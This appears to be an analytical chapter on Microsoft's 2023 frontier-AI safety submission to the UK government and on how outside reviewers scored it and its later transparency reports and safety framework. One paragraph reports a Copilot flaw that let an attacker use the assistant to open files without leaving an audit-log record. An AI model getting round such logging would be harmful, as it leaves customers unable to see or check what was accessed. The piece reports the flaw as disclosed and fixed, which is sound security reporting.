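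The practice on incidents covered any compromise of a company's systems, which would include the email intrusion. Microsoft wrote that it exchanged intelligence about attackers with those best placed to use it, but it did not promise there to report its own failures. The Cyber Safety Review Board later recommended that cloud companies tell the US government about every suspected state-backed attack on their systems, even when the law didn't require it.

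### The annual transparency reports

Microsoft promised to publish a yearly report on how it managed AI, and it has largely kept that promise. Hutson and Crampton (2025) announced the second report in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* and dated the first to May 2024. The third came out on 1 September 2026, so each gap was somewhat longer than a year.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* gives far more figures than the submission did. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. It also reviewed more than 450 "sensitive uses", such as systems that could affect someone's access to healthcare. Its AI Red Team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as in 2024. The Security Response Center handled over 11,000 submissions in 2025, but that total does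 not separate AI flaws from others.

These figures show how busy the reviewers were, but not how often a review stopped a release or forced a major change, which would be better evidence of whether the process works.

The case studies are more useful. Microsoft first tested its image generator, MAI-Image-1, without safeguards and found that it could produce some harmful pictures. It then added filters and tested again. It found that an innocent request, such as one for people jumping on a trampoline, could produce pictures of children even though the request hadn't mentioned them. The team made the filters stricter, accepting that they would block some harmless pictures too. For the next version, staff checked more than 2,000 images by hand and found "a very small number" that might be harmful, but Microsoft did not give the exact figure. It wrote much less about MAI-Thinking-1, its general-purpose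 reasoning model, which is closer to what the British government meant by frontier AI. It listed the main risks, including cyber misuse, and described a gradual release, but gave no test results.

Microsoft also disclosed a security flaw in Copilot, its AI assistant. Outside researchers had found that an attacker could use the assistant to open files without leaving a record in the customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. The company had a second set of logs to search this time, but in 2023 it had lacked the records to establish how its key was stolen.

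Governments have more access now than they did in 2023. Microsoft has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute that let government experts test its models and safeguards. It has also published summaries of the data used to train some of its models, under a California law and a European code of practice. The yearly reports cover models Microsoft has already built, so they can't give governments the warning before training that the guidance described.

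## How outside reviewers rated the submission

Microsoft's submission received its first scores within days, when the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge published a comparison of the six companies' answers with the government's 42 practices. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave Microsoft 75%, level with Google DeepMind and behind only Anthropic.

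Fifteen reviewers did the scoring, including Oxford and Cambridge researchers, specialists in AI regulation and forecasting, and people who work on the security of language models. They gave 2 points where an answer met a practice, 1 where it might have and 0 where it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score.

| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Where it did well | Where it lost most |
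|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | Capability scaling (the only published policy) | Training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | Fairly good throughout; a team that vets requests to use data | Capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | Security | Capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | Safety research | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | Physical security of datacentres | Reporting and information sharing |
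| Meta | 48% | 40 | Research on AI risks | Security of model weights, misuse |

(The points follow from the percentages, since only one whole number fits each.)

The reviewers called Microsoft's security controls "excellent", but they wanted a stronger commitment to protecting model weights, for instance through *multi-party authorization*. This rule requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action, such as copying the weights, so one disloyal employee, or one hacker using an employee's account, can't take the model alone. Microsoft's submission doesn't mention any such rule.

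Microsoft lost most of its points on capability scaling. The reviewers said it "simply refers" to OpenAI's unfinished Risk-Informed Development Policy. That is a little harsh, because Microsoft also described the DSB, its joint review board with OpenAI, which the reviewers' summary leaves out. Scaling was worth 14 points and Microsoft lost 21 in total, so it lost at least seven on other practices. Some of those were for two practices that no company met: inviting outsiders to examine training data, and preparing to withdraw a model quickly if people misused it badly.

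### What the percentages can bear

Microsoft beat OpenAI by one point, worth about 1.2%. Changing a single "maybe" to "meets" would add the same amount. The order of the three companies in the middle is not meaningful. The reviewers described their work as rapid and invited criticism.

The percentages measure each company's share of the available points, not the share of practices it met. The reviewers wrote that no company was meeting more than 82% of the practices, but 82% is Anthropic's share of the points. Microsoft's 63 points could mean that it clearly met 31 practices and possibly met one more, or that it clearly met 21 and possibly met the other 21. A company whose answer left the reviewers unsure about every practice would have scored 50% and finished ahead of Meta.

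A bigger problem is that every practice counts equally. Preparing to pause a dangerous model earns two points, the same as using watermarks. A company that failed all seven practices on capability scaling, from assessing risks to preparing to pause, but did everything else perfectly would score 70 out of 84, or 83%, and come first. If Microsoft earned nothing for scaling, counting that area twice would cut its score from 75% to 64%. The reviewers published their marks for each practice in an open spreadsheet and encouraged readers to try other scores.

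The reviewers gave companies more credit for having a policy than for how strict it was. Anthropic did well on scaling because it had published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, later compared that policy with the same chapter of the government's guidance. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* argues that Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than other industries tolerate, and recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify. So even the best answer on scaling had serious gaps, and Microsoft's was much less detailed.

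It may not have been fair to mark the companies against this list at all. The reviewers described the 42 practices as policies that companies "should be following", while the government described them only as a menu. The final text also came out on the same day as the companies' answers, and at least one company seems to have written without it. The reviewers thought Anthropic lost most of its points on training data because it had taken the heading to mean data from users, which it would have been unlikely to do with the detailed practices to hand. Microsoft may have made the same mistake, since much of its chapter on data is about copyright and customers' data.

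The reviewers also marked Microsoft and OpenAI separately, although Microsoft had asked for the two answers to be read together. Reading them together fills some gaps. For example, Microsoft did not say whether the DSB could block a release, but OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy models above a certain capability threshold. If the reviewers had taken the better of the two answers on each practice, the companies would have scored at least 63 points and probably more, since Microsoft was stronger on security and OpenAI on research. A joint mark would still have been poor on scaling, where both companies relied on the same unfinished policy.

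### Soares and Gray's rankings

Nate Soares, who had criticised the government for not asking for independent risk assessments, also ranked the six answers. Matthew Gray, who had read them more closely, gave his own ranking. Both judged how good the policies were rather than how well they matched the guidance.

| Company | Leverhulme Centre review | Soares | Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | Joint 1 |
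| OpenAI | 4 | 2 | Joint 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Joint 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | Joint 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Soares and Gray both ranked Microsoft fourth, between Google DeepMind and Amazon. Soares thought Microsoft was only slightly worse than Google DeepMind and far better than Amazon, while Gray thought it was much worse than Google DeepMind and modestly better than Amazon.

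Soares considered none of the six policies close to adequate. He believed that any technical progress towards AI smarter than humans carried an unacceptable risk, so no company could have met his standard while it kept building stronger models. For readers who don't share that belief, his ranking is therefore more useful than his verdict. He also asked whether each company at least claimed to have the right priorities, which was a much lower test. Anthropic and OpenAI passed. Microsoft barely passed or narrowly failed, and Soares suspected it did that well because of its relationship with OpenAI.

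Gray saw Microsoft as an experienced technology company that was going along with OpenAI's plans. He thought it cared mostly about near-term security and was more interested in running the datacentres for frontier models than in bringing about a rapid leap in AI. This focus on security explains most of the difference between his assessment and the Leverhulme Centre's. Eight of the 42 practices concern security, so a company with good general security earns many points from them. Gray looked for signs that a company had thought about how its models might cause a disaster, and he found few in Microsoft's answer.

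In an early draft, Soares ranked Microsoft above Google DeepMind. On a quick reading, he thought Google DeepMind was steering the discussion towards short-term problems such as bias, and that Microsoft was less evasive. Gray persuaded him otherwise, arguing that Google DeepMind's answers were at least as good as Microsoft's in all nine areas, and that it had brought up bias as part of its track record, not to avoid harder subjects. Google DeepMind had explicitly considered a user getting help to assemble a bioweapon. Gray said Microsoft never mentioned biological risks, nuclear risks or catastrophes.

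Gray was wrong about biological risks, though the error does not undermine his ranking. Microsoft wrote that outside red-teamers would test for dangerous capabilities, "including related to biosecurity and cybersecurity". This is the submission's only reference to biological risk, and it concerns tests Microsoft was still preparing for models it might train in the future. Gray was right that Microsoft did not discuss nuclear risks or catastrophes. Google DeepMind, by contrast, mentioned biological and chemical weapons in its introduction and said it was developing tests for biosecurity, cybersecurity, manipulation and self-replication.

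Microsoft ran its own products and chose its own customers, so it needed its own view of what could go wrong, even though OpenAI had covered these dangers in the companion document.

Gray doubted that anyone could learn much by comparing the documents. He thought there was little to evaluate unless a company argued with the request or gave a plainly bad answer. Microsoft offered up to $15,000 for reports of AI flaws and OpenAI up to $20,000, and he asked whether that difference mattered. He wanted to look at the companies' track records and other statements. Soares likewise cared more about behaviour than written answers.

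Microsoft's record supports their point. The submission described a review process that looked sound, but Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. The Leverhulme Centre's reviewers praised security most, and a US inquiry later found Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The reviewers could not have known the inquiry's findings, but the email intrusion it examined was already public.

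### The White House commitments, scored in 2025

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) partly checked companies' conduct by splitting the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Microsoft got 22 points (73.3%) and came fourth of 16 companies, behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80%) and Google (76.7%). The average was 53%.

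Microsoft got full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and for labelling AI-generated content. The labelling result means less, because 14 of the 16 companies got full marks, many because they made no audio or visual models. Microsoft scored 67% on the security of model weights, the same as OpenAI and Anthropic, while 11 companies scored zero. It missed the remaining point because the scorers did not find enough evidence of a programme for detecting insider threats. Its 2023 submission had mentioned insider monitoring, but evidently only in too little detail to earn the point.

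Microsoft's worst result was 33% on red-teaming, the subject of the longest chapter in its submission. It earned the point for internal testing but not the points for external testing or for covering all the risks named in the commitment. In October 2023 Microsoft had only planned external testing, and more than a year later its public documents still did not satisfy the scorers. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, so outsiders may have tested a Microsoft model even though the company received no point for it.

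Their method is more transparent than the Leverhulme Centre's, and it shows how much judgement this kind of marking involves. Two scorers working independently disagreed in almost a quarter of cases, even though they could answer only "yes" or "no". The companies' ranking also depends on the weights. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, instead of each indicator, Microsoft rises to 74% and overtakes Google, on 72%.

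This was a good result for Microsoft, but the scoring left out capability scaling, the weakest area of its submission, because the White House commitments did not include it.

### Published safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work with SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. Microsoft's framework, published in February 2025, scored 18%, which equalled the median and tied with Amazon for sixth place. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%.

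Microsoft's score fell from 75% to 18% even though its framework contains the thresholds and the promise to pause that were missing in 2023. The markers were now comparing it with what they would expect of a nuclear operator, and they gave lower marks for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm commitments. A company that had adopted the best provision written by any of the 12 companies for each criterion would have scored only 54%.

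| Part of risk management | Microsoft | Median | Highest company score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 13% | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 28% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 25% | 20% | 49% |

Microsoft did better than most on safeguards and oversight but tied for last on identifying risks. That category covers explaining why a company tracks some dangers and not others, looking for new ones, and working out how a model's abilities could lead to harm. Gray had made a similar complaint two years earlier. Microsoft's framework names biological and nuclear weapons, but reviewers gave few marks for listing dangers without explaining the reasoning.

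There are reasons for caution here too. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the frameworks promised, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third. The choice of criteria can also matter as much as the company. Meta, which was last in all three rankings in 2023, came fourth in this one, largely because its framework sets out how particular disasters might unfold and how it would monitor its models after release.

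The best-known scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, doesn't cover Microsoft. In the 2026 edition, a panel of experts grades nine companies from A to F: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. The summer 2025 edition covered seven companies and also left out Microsoft. In 2026, the panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause. Microsoft made a similar promise in February 2025, but the index doesn't assess whether Microsoft has kept it.
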